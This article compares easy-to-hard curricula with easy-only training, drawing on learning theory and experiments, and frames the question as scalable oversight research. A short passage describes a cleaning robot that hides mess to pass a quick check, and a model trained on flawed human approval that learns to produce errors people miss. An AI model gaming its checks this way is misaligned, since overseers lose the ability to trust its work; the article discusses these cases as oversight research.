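# Easy-to-hard curricula and easy-only training: two supervision regimes and what each shows about hard problems

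## What separates a curriculum from easy-only training

In machine learning, a curriculum is a training schedule that starts with easy examples and works up to hard ones, all with correct answers attached. Easy-only training gives the model correct answers to easy problems but never to hard ones. Researchers test both kinds of model on hard problems, and people loosely describe both kinds of training as going from easy to hard. A curriculum requires more knowledge from the trainers, because someone must be able to answer the hard problems before the curriculum can include them.

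Suppose some researchers want a language model to solve competition mathematics. They have a large stock of graded school algebra exercises, such as 3x + 5 = 20, each with its answer. They also have competition problems, including one from MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems with worked solutions that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. The problem is to multiply the real parts of the two complex solutions of x² + 2x = i, and the answer is (1 − √2)/2. Many people who can do the school exercises could not find that answer or tell whether someone else's was right.

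In an easy-to-hard curriculum, researchers might train a model on algebra first and then on thousands of competition problems with their answers. They would then test it on competition problems that were not in the training set. A good score could come from the competition answers or from the earlier algebra training. To find out whether the order mattered, the researchers would train a second copy of the model on the same material in shuffled order.

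In the easy-only version, the algebra and the test are the same, but the researchers use the competition answers only to mark the test, never to train the model. Anything the model gets right therefore comes from what it could already do and what it learned from the algebra. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, ran something close to this version on MATH, which sorts its problems into five levels. They used questions with solutions and answers from levels 1 to 3, and only the questions from levels 4 and 5.

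### The terms

A *label* is the correct information people give a model about a training problem: the answer, a demonstration of how to reach it, or a judgment that a proposed solution is right or wrong. A test's answer key is not a label, because the model does not train on it. A *hard problem* is one that people find difficult to answer or to check reliably. Competition mathematics is hard in this sense for most people. Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students an hour to solve 20 MATH problems, calculating by hand. The lowest score was 8, from a student who does not like mathematics, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 18.

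A *curriculum* is training that starts on easy labeled examples and ends on the full target mix, which includes hard labeled examples. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) includes that end point in its formal definition. A curriculum can have as few as two stages. In one of the paper's experiments, a neural network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart by training first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on the general shapes. As a check, Bengio and colleagues also tried stopping after the first stage, which is easy-only training, and reported poor results.

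*Easy-only training* is training in which no hard problem is labeled. The resulting model's performance on hard test problems is its *easy-to-hard generalization*. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) use the phrase this way in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They distinguish it from curriculum learning, which they describe as trying to improve hard-test performance by finding the best order for the training data. They count even a few labeled examples in the prompt as training, although these leave the model's parameters unchanged.

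A score after easy-only training means little without a lower and an upper reference point. The lower one, the *untrained baseline*, is the same model's performance on hard problems with no training on the task, although a language model has already processed a great deal of text by then. For a language model, this baseline is usually the zero-shot score, where the prompt contains the question and no solved examples. The upper one, the *hard-label ceiling*, is the same model's performance after training on labeled hard data. To measure it, Hase and colleagues use the same number of examples as in the easy-only run, all of them hard, whereas Sun and colleagues train on all five levels of MATH. The ceiling is not always a maximum, since some of the easy-only models in Sun and colleagues' study beat models trained on every level. For that reason, Sun and colleagues chose not to report the share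 of the gap that easy-only training closes.

In each of four training regimes, the model receives the easy problems with their labels. The regimes differ only in what the model receives on hard problems.

| What the model receives on hard problems | Regime | The algebra case | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers, in random order | Random-order training | Algebra and competition problems shuffled together, all with answers | Comparison runs of Bengio and colleagues |
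| Questions and answers, late | Curriculum | Algebra first, then competition problems with answers | Two-stage shape training of Bengio and colleagues |
| Questions only | Easy-only training with unlabeled hard questions | Algebra with answers, competition problems without | Reinforcement learning of Sun and colleagues |
| Nothing | Easy-only training without hard questions | Algebra alone | Easy-to-hard runs of Hase and colleagues |

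A curriculum can contain exactly the same information as random-order training and differ only in timing, but it differs from either form of easy-only training in the information itself. Unlabeled hard questions are also useful, since a model can attempt them and a second model can score the attempts. The literature has no separate name for training that includes them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, apply "easy-to-hard generalization" to a mix of reliably labeled easy examples and unlabeled hard ones, while Hase and colleagues apply it to training with no hard material.

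### Why the hard answers may be missing

Interest in easy-only training comes largely from *scalable oversight*, the problem of giving a model a good training signal when people cannot easily judge its output. The term also covers methods for solving that problem. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrated the problem with an office-cleaning robot. The goal is an office that would please somebody who spent hours inspecting it, but nobody has hours to spend on every training attempt, so the trainers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot could pass that check by hiding the mess. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, focused instead on systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, where longer inspection would not necessarily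 help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes both definitions and reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using such oversight protocols in production. Burns and colleagues distinguish two approaches. One is to help people supervise better, for example with a model that criticizes another model's work. The other, which easy-only training follows, is to rely on the trained model to generalize beyond what people can supervise.

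Labels for hard problems can be missing because they cost too much, because experts get them wrong, or because nobody knows the answer. Trainers have different options in each case.

When the obstacle is cost, hard labels are scarce but they exist. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind document, argues that even if people with AI assistance could decide whether a very powerful future model's action was acceptable, doing so for every action in training would be too expensive. A developer could still pay for some hard labels and build a curriculum that ends on them. The set-up that Amodei and colleagues proposed for studying oversight also provides scarce labels. Their learning agent gets its true reward on a small fraction of episodes, chosen at random or at the agent's request, and that fraction can include hard episodes.

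Another obstacle is that experts label some hard problems incorrectly. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to resist a web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who hold or are pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answer 65 percent correctly, or 74 percent on a more lenient count that discounts cases the experts themselves flagged afterwards. Skilled people from outside the field reach 34 percent with web access and an average of more than half an hour per question, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A curriculum whose final stage used answers like these would train the model on many mistakes. Some tasks also require more knowledge than any one specialist has. For these, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) combines the few full labels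 available with a larger number of weaker labels that only rule an answer out.

Sometimes nobody has the answer to a hard problem. Sun and colleagues give the example of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. Referees can at least review a proposed proof of one of these. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tasks that have no clear criterion and on which people make systematic errors in judgment, such as deciding what a set of correlated experiments implies about the safety of a new AI system. If people approve wrong outputs on these tasks, training on their approval teaches the model to produce errors that people do not notice. No curriculum is available in such cases, because there would be no correct answers for its last stage.

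Easy-only training is meant for hard problems that people can't label reliably. Experiments can only imitate that situation, because someone has to know the hard answers to grade the test. Hase and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work. They could evaluate only on data that people had labeled reliably, and their findings may not extend to questions, such as unsolved scientific ones, for which almost no amount of human effort yields a reliable label.

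### What counts as hard

Researchers have sorted problems into easy and hard by several measures. School grade is the most natural for exam questions. Difficulty levels in the MATH dataset follow the ratings of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. The opening problems of a contest for younger pupils are often level 1, and problems from the much harder AIME exam are level 5. But the levels are relative to the subject, so a level-5 problem in prealgebra may not be harder than a level-3 problem in precalculus. Other measures are the number of reasoning steps in a worked solution and the size of the problem. *Curriculum Learning for Handwritten Text Line Recognition* (Louradour and Kermorvant, 2013) used size, training a network on short sequences of handwriting before moving to all of them.

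Difficulty can also be measured with a model, usually by its loss, which rises as the model assigns less probability to the correct answer. Hase and colleagues used six human measures and one based on loss, and found that accuracy was lower on harder test data by all seven. But the measures correlated only weakly with one another, so a question near the top of one ranking could be in the middle of another.

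Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, pushed the comparison further with a method from educational testing. They took the recorded answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks and fitted a formula in which every model *j* has an ability θ and every question *i* a difficulty β:

P(model *j* answers question *i* correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

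Difficulty is scaled so that a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it. The resulting model difficulties barely tracked human measures of difficulty. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty (1 would be perfect agreement), which was among the highest values found. On MATH the same correlation was −0.08. Answer length had a correlation of 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, where longer answers tended to go with easier questions. These results do not flatly contradict the decline in accuracy that Hase and colleagues saw, because average accuracy can fall from one broad band of questions to the next even when the ranking inside each band is close to random. The two groups also used different models and partly different data.

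Kordi and colleagues conclude that human measures of difficulty suit the study of language models poorly. That seems right for a curriculum, whose ordering only has to help the model learn. *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning* (2018) used another classifier to rank the examples when human difficulty scores were unreliable or too expensive. But human difficulty matters when easy-only training is meant to simulate a world without hard labels, because what people find hard determines which labels will be missing. Model-based difficulty still helps in interpreting the result. If the problems that stump people are easy for the model, a high score on them is weak evidence that anything carried over from the easy training.

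### Two questions

Someone who has labels for every problem and wants the best possible model needs to know whether the order of the examples helps. The *order effect* measures this as accuracy on hard problems after a curriculum minus accuracy after training on the same labeled data in random order. Without labels for the hard problems, the question is whether learning carries over from labeled problems to unlabeled ones. The *transfer effect* is accuracy on hard problems after easy-only training minus the accuracy of the untrained baseline.

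A hypothetical example shows how the order effect can change without changing the transfer effect. Suppose a model solves 20 percent of the hard test problems with no task training, 32 percent after easy-only training, 40 percent after training on all the labels in random order, and 43 percent after a curriculum on those same labels. The order effect is the 3-point difference between the curriculum and random order, and the transfer effect is the 12-point difference between easy-only training and no task training. With the random-order run as the hard-label ceiling, easy-only training has closed 12 of the 20 points between baseline and ceiling, or 60 percent, a ratio that Hase and colleagues call the Supervision Gap Recovered. If the curriculum reached 50 percent instead of 43, the order effect would rise to 10 points, but the transfer effect would still be 12 because its calculation doesn't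 include the curriculum run.

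## What the definitions and theory imply about hard problems

### The end point of a curriculum

Bengio and colleagues define a curriculum as a sequence of training distributions, which are rules for how often the model meets each example. They write z for one example. In supervised learning z is a pair (x, y), meaning a question together with its correct answer. P(z) is the target distribution, the mix of examples that the model should ultimately learn from. A number λ runs from 0 at the start of the curriculum to 1 at the end, and at each λ every example has a weight W_λ(z) between 0 and 1. At stage λ the model trains on examples drawn from

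Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) P(z)

where ∝ means "proportional to", since the products need rescaling to add up to 1.

Every weight must also equal 1 at the end of the sequence (W_1(z) = 1), which makes Q_1 the same as P. No weight may fall as λ rises, so an example that has joined the training set stays in it. The entropy of Q_λ, which measures how varied the examples are, must rise with λ.

A small example uses the eight three-bit strings from 000 to 111, each with a correct answer of 0 or 1, and a distribution P that gives each string probability 1/8. A string is easy if it has at most one 1, so four strings are easy and four are hard. "Hard" here is only a name for strings with more 1s, since a person could check any of them at a glance. A two-stage curriculum gives the easy strings weight 1 throughout, and gives the hard strings weight 0 at first and weight 1 later. The entropy rises from 2 bits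 to 3. Each easy string's share of the training examples falls from a quarter to an eighth, although its weight stays the same.

None of the conditions involves difficulty. A sequence that began with the four hard strings and then added the easy ones would also meet them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not defined "easy", and they leave the choice of order to whoever designs the curriculum. But because z includes the answer and every weight ends at 1, the last stage of any curriculum is training on the labeled target distribution, including its hard examples.

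In easy-only training, the hard examples have weight 0 from start to finish. With the three-bit strings, this means training only on the early stage of the curriculum. Easy-only training would fit the definition of a curriculum if P contained only the easy examples, but the hard test problems would then have probability zero under P, so the target would exclude the problems people want solved. Stopping a curriculum early does not always produce easy-only training, because the definition permits small positive weights on hard examples from the start. With such weights, the model is trained on hard labels however soon training stops.

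### Which minimum the model reaches

Bengio and colleagues hypothesized that such a schedule might help in the same way as a continuation method. Training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to reduce a cost function, usually the average loss on the training examples. For a deep network this function has many local minima, where no small change to θ reduces it further, and some of them correspond to better models than others. A continuation method replaces the single cost function with a family of functions C_λ(θ), where C_0 is a smoothed version that is easy to minimize and C_1 is the original. The method minimizes C_0, then gradually raises λ to 1 while keeping θ at a local minimum of C_λ. The aim is to reach a good minimum of C_1, though it isn't guaranteed to be the best one.

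In a curriculum, C_λ is the average loss on examples drawn from Q_λ, so C_1 is the average loss on the full labeled mix. Random-order training minimizes the same C_1, but the order can affect which minimum of C_1 the model reaches and how fast.

Easy-only training minimizes C_0 and stops. If someone replaced the correct answer to every hard problem with a different one, an easy-only run with the same random seed would produce exactly the same model, and only its test score would change. The same swap would alter the last stage of a curriculum, because the hard answers are part of C_1. An argument about reaching better minima of C_1 therefore gives no reason to expect good answers to hard problems from a model that never trained on C_1.

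### The measures as formulas

Write A for accuracy on hard test problems, with a subscript for the training that came before. The two effects are then

order effect = A_curriculum − A_random

transfer effect = A_easy − A_untrained

and the Supervision Gap Recovered, as Hase and colleagues define it, is

SGR = (A_easy − A_untrained) / (A_ceiling − A_untrained)

where A_ceiling is the hard-label ceiling. The order effect and the transfer effect have no term in common, so no arithmetic leads from one to the other.

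If researchers use the random-order run as their ceiling, SGR and the order effect both depend on that run's score, which can mislead. Suppose that, in the earlier hypothetical example, better tuning raised the random-order score from 40 percent to 44. The order effect would drop from 3 points to −1, and SGR would drop from 60 percent to 50, although the easy-only model had not changed.

SGR is also a ratio, so it is unstable when the untrained model scores close to the ceiling. If the untrained model scores 60 percent and the ceiling is 62, a single point of accuracy moves SGR by 50 percentage points. SGR can also be 100 percent while most of the hard problems remain unsolved, as when the untrained model scores 20 percent and both the easy-only model and the ceiling reach 24. It exceeds 100 percent when easy training beats hard training, and it is negative when easy training makes the model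 worse at hard problems.

### When the easy labels fit two rules

Suppose the correct answer for each three-bit string is its XOR, which is 1 when the number of 1s is odd. A rival rule is OR, which is 1 when the string has at least one 1.

| String | Group | XOR (correct) | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Easy | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | Easy | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | Easy | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | Easy | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | Hard | 0 | 1 |
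| 101 | Hard | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | Hard | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | Hard | 1 | 1 |

The rules agree on every easy string. A learner that sees the easy labels and settles on OR will get 111 right and the other hard strings wrong. It will score 25 percent on the hard strings, while guessing would average 50 percent. More easy data could not help, because the learner has already learned every easy string.

OR is one of 2⁴ = 16 Boolean functions that fit the easy labels perfectly, because those labels fix the answers to four strings and leave the other four open. One of the 16 is right on all four hard strings, four are right on three, six are right on two, four are right on one, and one is right on none. Adding one hard label, 011 → 0, eliminates OR and seven others. All eight labels together leave only XOR, regardless of their order.

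Easy labels can still be enough for some learners. A learner that can only represent XORs of some subset of the bits could work out which bits count from the strings with a single 1, and would then answer every hard string correctly. But the learner's restriction, not the easy labels, would pick XOR from the 16 candidates. A perfect score on the easy strings would not show whether a learner had that restriction or a preference for OR.

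The transfer effect and SGR distinguish the two learners, but the order effect does not. Any learner that fits all eight labels scores 100 percent on the hard strings whether it saw the eight strings in order or shuffled, so the order effect is zero. (There are so few inputs that a fully labeled run is tested on strings it trained on, so it only has to fit them.) If the untrained baseline is guessing, the learner that settles on OR has a transfer effect of −25 points and an SGR of −50 percent, while the learner restricted to XORs has a transfer effect of 50 points and an SGR of 100 percent.

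### Proofs about curricula

Most of the mathematical work on curricula assumes that labels for the hard examples are available. In *Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions*, Weinshall and Amir (2018) set out to provide guarantees that they said were missing even for simple problems. They define an example's difficulty as the best available model's loss on it. For linear regression, this reduces to Ψ, the distance between the example's label and the best model's prediction. Computing Ψ requires the label, so even sorting the examples by difficulty requires an answer to each one.

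Weinshall and Amir then ask how much closer to the best parameters a single training step brings the model, on average, when the example has difficulty Ψ. They measure progress as the drop in squared distance. With step size η, it works out to

progress = B − 4η² E[‖x‖²] Ψ²

where E[‖x‖²] is the average squared length of the inputs and B collects terms that do not depend on Ψ. Harder examples make for slower progress. Consider a model with a single weight that is off by 1, inputs that all equal 1, and η = 0.1. An example whose label matches the best model exactly moves the weight to a distance of 0.8, so the squared distance falls from 1 to 0.64. If the label is 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability, the weight ends up 0.4 or 1.2 away, and the squared distance averages 0.80. The hard example helps less because its label is noisy.

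The proof assumes that labels are as likely to be too high as too low, and its formula assumes that inputs have the same distribution at every level of difficulty. A hard example in this sense is an ordinary question with an unusual answer. Competition problems, by contrast, differ from school exercises in the questions themselves, and their answers may be free of noise.

Weinshall and Amir prove a similar result for hinge loss, a standard loss function for sorting inputs into two classes. In both cases the loss is convex, so it has no inferior local minima, and random-order training also reaches the best model. A curriculum could therefore improve only the speed of training. For deep networks, where the loss is not convex, *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning* reports that a curriculum always sped up learning but only sometimes improved the final result.

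Weinshall and Amir also explain why the opposite advice, to focus on hard examples, often works. If two examples have the same Ψ and the steps are small enough, the model learns faster from the one on which its current loss is higher. A good schedule would therefore choose examples on which the best model has low loss and the current model still has high loss.

Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, go beyond convex costs. They give each labeled example a utility of e^(−loss), which is 1 when the model fits the example perfectly and approaches 0 as the loss grows. Random-order training, on this account, looks for the parameters θ with the highest average utility, U(θ). A curriculum draws example i with probability pᵢ, which is larger for easier examples, and this changes the objective to

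U_p(θ) = U(θ) + Cov(U_θ, p)

The last term is the covariance between an example's utility and its probability, and it is high when the model does best on the most probable examples. Hacohen and Weinshall assume that the parameters with the highest U also have the highest covariance. Under this assumption, the same parameters also maximize U_p, and the gap in value between them and any other parameters is at least as large under U_p as under U.

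The guarantee extends to easy-only training if the best solution has the highest covariance with p. The early stages of Hacohen and Weinshall's algorithm give all the probability to the easiest examples, and under that assumption the best solution stays the same. The assumption is false for the three-bit strings. XOR fits all eight strings, so its utility is 1 everywhere and its covariance with p is zero. OR fits the easy strings better than the hard ones, so its covariance is positive. With all the probability on the easy strings, XOR and OR tie. A curriculum can still succeed because its final stage restores the original objective. Easy-only training has no such stage, and checking the assumption in advance would require the hard labels.

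### Generalizing to unseen inputs

The sixteen-function problem leaves open which function a real neural network would learn. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) study this question for Boolean functions in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*. They train a network on one part of the possible inputs and test it on another, held-out part. In the idealized version, the network is trained on every input in the training part and fits them all, so any errors on the held-out part must come from the kind of function it tends to learn among those that fit. They write that "all bets are off" unless there is some reason for the network to extrapolate correctly.

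To describe these preferences, Abbe and colleagues write each bit as +1 or −1, with −1 standing for a 1. Every Boolean function then becomes a sum of products of bits, and its degree is the number of bits in its longest product. XOR of three bits is x₁x₂x₃, which has degree 3. On the easy strings, though, a simpler formula gives identical values:

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2

The formula equals 1 when all the bits are +1 and −1 when exactly one of them is −1, as XOR does. On the hard strings it gives −3 or −5. If we read any negative number as the answer 1, the formula computes OR.

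Of all the functions that fit the training inputs, a formula like this puts the least weight on high-degree products. Abbe and colleagues call it the min-degree interpolator. They prove that several simple kinds of network learn it or something close to it. One proof covers random features models, in which only the last layer trains. It requires a suitable activation function, and the number of bits that matter must stay fixed while the total number of bits grows without limit. Other proofs cover two kinds of linear network that start from small parameters and are trained on linear functions with one bit frozen.

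Their experiments with Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, gave similar results. In one, the target was the XOR of two bits out of fifteen, and the training data left out every input in which both bits were 1. The Transformer learned a function very close to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which again amounts to OR.

For longer strings, the low-degree formula can be very wrong. Suppose the target is the XOR of k bits and the network trains on strings with at most r 1s, where r is less than k. Abbe and colleagues prove that the average squared error of the min-degree interpolator is then larger than the square of (k − 1 choose r), the number of ways to pick r things from k − 1. With three bits and r = 1, the bound is 4. The true error is 8, because the formula is off by 4 on each of the four hard strings. Always answering 0, halfway between the two possible values, would give an error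 of 1. With fifteen bits and training strings of up to six 1s, the bound is above 9 million.

That theorem is about a formula that a network may not learn exactly. Abbe and colleagues found that ordinary multilayer networks learned a mixture of the low-degree formula and the true function. Transformers could also avoid the bias when nearly all the input bits mattered, so the three-bit example may be too small for the prediction to hold. Another exception was a Transformer with causal attention, in which each position can draw only on earlier ones, as in most language models. When it also lacked position information and the relevant bits were in certain places, it gave about half the weight to the true function. The results establish a tendency toward low-degree answers in some networks on some logical tasks, but not what a language model will do with mathematics problems.

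In the same paper, Abbe and colleagues use this tendency to design a curriculum, which they call Degree-Curriculum. Training begins on labeled strings with few 1s. Each time the loss becomes small, strings with more 1s are added, until all the training strings are included. With this curriculum, a multilayer network learned the XOR of 30 bits from fewer than 100,000 examples. The same network failed to learn it from 100,000 examples without a curriculum.

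The low-degree formula suggests why. Across all eight three-bit strings, XOR is uncorrelated with any single bit, so a network that starts on the full mix gets little indication of which bits matter. On the easy strings, each relevant bit does correlate with the answer, and the formula x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 includes all three. If the strings had a fourth, irrelevant bit, the formula would leave it out. After the easy stage, the network gets the hard strings wrong but has identified the relevant bits, and training on the hard labels can then correct how it combines them. The same network can therefore show a large positive order effect and a negative transfer effect on the same task. It would be a mistake to conclude from the curriculum's success at 30 bits that the network had worked out the long strings from the short ones.

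The missing information can come from symmetries instead of hard labels. For example, XOR gives the same answer when its input bits are rearranged, and assuming this symmetry could help a learner rule out many wrong functions. Abbe and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to counter the low-degree bias by penalizing networks that violate a symmetry. This approach helps only if the trainers know which symmetries the hard answers obey.

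### Guarantees without hard labels

Domain adaptation, another branch of theory, studies a situation much like easy-only training. A learner has labeled data from a source, such as one group's email, and must perform well on a target, such as a new user's email, for which it has few or no labels. Difficulty is not part of the theory, but we can treat the easy problems as the source and the hard problems as the target.

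Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove an upper limit on the target error. Suppose the learner picks a rule from some class of rules H. In terms of easy and hard problems, and leaving out a term for sampling error, the limit is

error on hard ≤ error on easy + D + J

D measures how differently the rules in H behave on the two kinds of problem. To find it, take any two rules in H and compare how often they disagree on easy problems with how often they disagree on hard ones. D is the largest such difference. J is the error on easy problems plus the error on hard problems of the single rule in H that does best on both together. (Ben-David and colleagues write J as λ.)

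If H contains only XOR and OR, the limit is exact for the three-bit strings. The two rules agree on every easy string and disagree on 75 percent of hard ones, so D is 0.75. XOR is right on every string, so J is 0. OR makes no errors on the easy strings, so the limit on its hard error is 75 percent, which equals its actual hard error. If H contains every Boolean function on three bits, D rises to 1 and the limit is 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing about the hard error.

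The theorem limits the error of the worst rule that fits the easy data. A particular learner may do much better, so easy-only training can succeed even when the limit is high. For example, for the learner that can only represent XORs of subsets of the bits, D is 0.5 and the theorem permits an error of 50 percent, yet that learner always finds the right rule from the easy labels.

Researchers can estimate D from unlabeled questions, and the error on easy problems from easy labels. Estimating J requires hard labels, because J includes an error on hard problems. Ben-David and colleagues expect J to be small in the cases they have in mind, since users mostly agree on what counts as spam. It is much less obvious that any one method of solving problems works for both school algebra and the hardest research questions.

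Their paper also covers the case where a few hard labels are available. The learner then minimizes a weighted average of its errors, with weight α on the hard labels and 1 − α on the easy ones. D and J contribute at most (1 − α)(D + J) to the gap between this average and the hard error, so putting half the weight on hard labels halves the allowance for mismatch. But when hard labels are few, giving them more weight increases sampling noise. The calculation includes the weight on each kind of example but not the order in which the examples are presented.

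*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that a cleverer algorithm cannot always make up for missing hard labels. It examines learners that receive labeled source examples and unlabeled target inputs, which corresponds to easy-only training with unlabeled hard questions. Many methods for this setting assume "covariate shift", which means that the correct label for a given input is the same in both domains. Mathematics satisfies this assumption automatically, because the answer to a question does not depend on which dataset the question is in. The paper proves that, even under covariate shift, no algorithm can guarantee success unless the two domains have similar inputs and some rule works well in both.

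One of their examples puts points at regular intervals along a line. The points at odd positions are the source and all have label 0, and the points at even positions are the target and all have label 1. The learner can choose only threshold rules, which assign 1 to everything left of some cutoff and 0 to everything right of it. Source and target points sit side by side, so their inputs are nearly as similar as possible, and each group is simple to classify alone. But no threshold does well on both groups, and a learner that fits the source perfectly is wrong about almost the whole target. Learning fails for a different reason in the example with three-bit strings. XOR correctly labels both the easy and hard inputs, but those inputs are too different for the easy labels to identify XOR as the rule.

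Ben-David and colleagues show that giving more weight to the easy problems that most resemble the hard ones can greatly improve results on one task and ruin them on another, even when nothing in the training data distinguishes the two tasks.

Unlabeled questions are still useful when stronger assumptions do hold. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the two domains relate and when a small class of rules contains a perfect one for the target. In some settings, however, most of those examples can be unlabeled target inputs, and the labeled source sample can be an ordinary size. Here the target inputs are hard questions, which people can often collect in large numbers without being able to answer them.

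## Experiments that change the order but keep the hard labels

In most experiments that measure the order effect, people could answer the hard examples without much trouble. An example usually counts as hard because it is longer or more varied, or because models get it wrong more often.

### The 2009 experiments

Bengio and colleagues trained a network in two stages on grey images of shapes, each 32 by 32 pixels. The easy images showed squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and the general images showed rectangles, ellipses and triangles. Position, size, orientation and shading varied in both sets, and the general shapes were harder only because their proportions varied too. The network trained on easy images until a chosen "switch epoch" and then on general images, with each epoch being one pass through 10,000 labeled images. Training lasted up to 256 epochs in total but stopped earlier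 if the error on a separate validation set reached a minimum. The test always used general shapes.

Bengio and colleagues tried switch epochs of 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, with 20 random starting points for each. A switch epoch of 0 means no curriculum, and they had tuned the network's settings for that baseline. Even so, the lowest test errors came from switching at epoch 128, which let the network spend half of its training time on the easy shapes.

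The curriculum network was also trained on more labeled images than the baseline. As a control, another network was trained on both sets together from the start. Its test error was significantly higher than the curriculum network's, and about the same as that of a curriculum that switched sets at epoch 16. Both the control and the curriculum network had the same labels available, so the curriculum network's lower error is due to the order of training.

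The second control, training on the easy shapes alone, "yielded poor results" on the same task where the curriculum succeeded. Bengio and colleagues, whose paper named curriculum learning, report no error rate for this run, so readers can't calculate the transfer effect. Guessing among three classes would give an error of about 67 percent, and a poor result might still be much better than that.

Their language-model experiment also began with an easy-only stage. A network learned to rank candidates for the last word of five-word passages from Wikipedia. The text supplies the correct word, so nobody had to label the passages. In the first pass, the curriculum used only passages made up of the 5,000 most common words, which left 270 million of the 631 million passages. Each later pass added another 5,000 words, up to 20,000. The test covered all 20,000 words throughout.

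For about the first billion updates, the curriculum network did worse on this test than a network trained on the full vocabulary from the start. Its error dropped when the vocabulary grew, because it quickly improved on the new words. It overtook the other network shortly after the last group of words was added. At the end, the average logarithm of the correct word's rank was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without. If these are natural logarithms, the correct word typically ranked about 16th instead of 17th.

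Another of their tests seems to show easy-only training beating full training. A linear classifier learned from 50 examples to separate two overlapping clouds of points. A point was easy if it fell on its own class's side of the best possible boundary. Training on only the easy points gave an average error of 16.3 percent, compared with 17.1 percent for training on all the points. Bengio and colleagues note that this is not yet a curriculum.

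The hard points in that test are noise that even the best possible boundary misclassifies. That boundary has an error of 15.9 percent for clouds of this shape. Leaving the hard points out therefore moved the classifier closer to the best boundary, which misclassifies all of them.

They also trained a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, on 200 examples with one update for each. Its error was lower when it began with examples whose irrelevant inputs were zero, or with examples far from the boundary. All of the labels were correct, so the curriculum did not help by avoiding label noise. But 200 updates is a short run, and the curriculum may only have made learning faster.

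### More than 25,000 image classifiers

Later experiments with photographs found no general benefit from ordering. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 models using schedules with three parts. A scoring function rated each image's difficulty, mainly by how consistently networks that had not trained on the image classified it correctly. A pacing function set how many images were in use at each point in training. The order determined whether the easiest images, the hardest images or a random selection came first. The random order was a control, because any benefit it shares with a curriculum must come from starting with a small training set.

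In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues combined 180 pacing functions with the three orders, which made 540 schedules. They ran each one three times on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs, for the equivalent of 100 passes through the data. Many schedules beat the average ordinary run, but with 540 schedules, some will do well by luck. To give ordinary training a similar chance, they made 540 ordinary runs, divided them into 180 groups of three, and took the average of the best group. No schedule was significantly better than that. On CIFAR-10, the highest average came from a random order.

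One likely reason is that networks learn easy images first anyway. Wu and colleagues tested many network designs and training methods and found that networks of the same family learned to classify images in much the same order, even from shuffled data. An easy-first schedule barely changed that order, and a hardest-first schedule changed it without improving accuracy.

Curricula did improve accuracy when training lasted only about five passes through the data, and improved it more when training lasted one, but they made no difference with half the usual number of steps. With one pass, a training set that grew in random order also beat ordinary training, so ordering by difficulty did not account for the whole gain. Curricula also helped by a large margin when Wu and colleagues scrambled 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the labels in CIFAR-100. The pattern was the same on two larger collections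 of food photographs.

These 2020 results are for image classifiers, and Wu and colleagues warn against extending them to very different tasks. The reported accuracy is for the whole test set, so it does not show how accurate the classifiers were on the hardest images.

### Schedules that leave out the hardest examples

Some of the schedules in that search were not curricula under the formal definition, because training ended before the hardest images were added. Each pacing function has a parameter *a*, the fraction of training that passes before the full training set is in use. Its values ranged from 0.01 to 1.6. At 1.6, reaching the full set would take 1.6 times the actual length of training. If the set starts at 20 percent of the data and grows linearly, it has reached 20 + 80/1.6 = 70 percent when training stops, so an easy-first model is never trained on the hardest 30 percent. A step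 schedule, which is designed to jump from its starting size to the full set, stays at its starting size throughout. One in six of the 180 pacing functions had this value of *a*.

In the experiments with scrambled labels, Wu and colleagues report that the best schedules at 20 and 60 percent noise amounted to ignoring all the noisy data. Their search included starting sizes of 80 and 40 percent, which are exactly the clean shares at those noise levels. It had no starting size of 60 percent, and they note that the same strategy was unavailable at 40 percent noise. So at two of the four noise levels, the best result came from leaving examples out, and the order of the rest contributed little or nothing.

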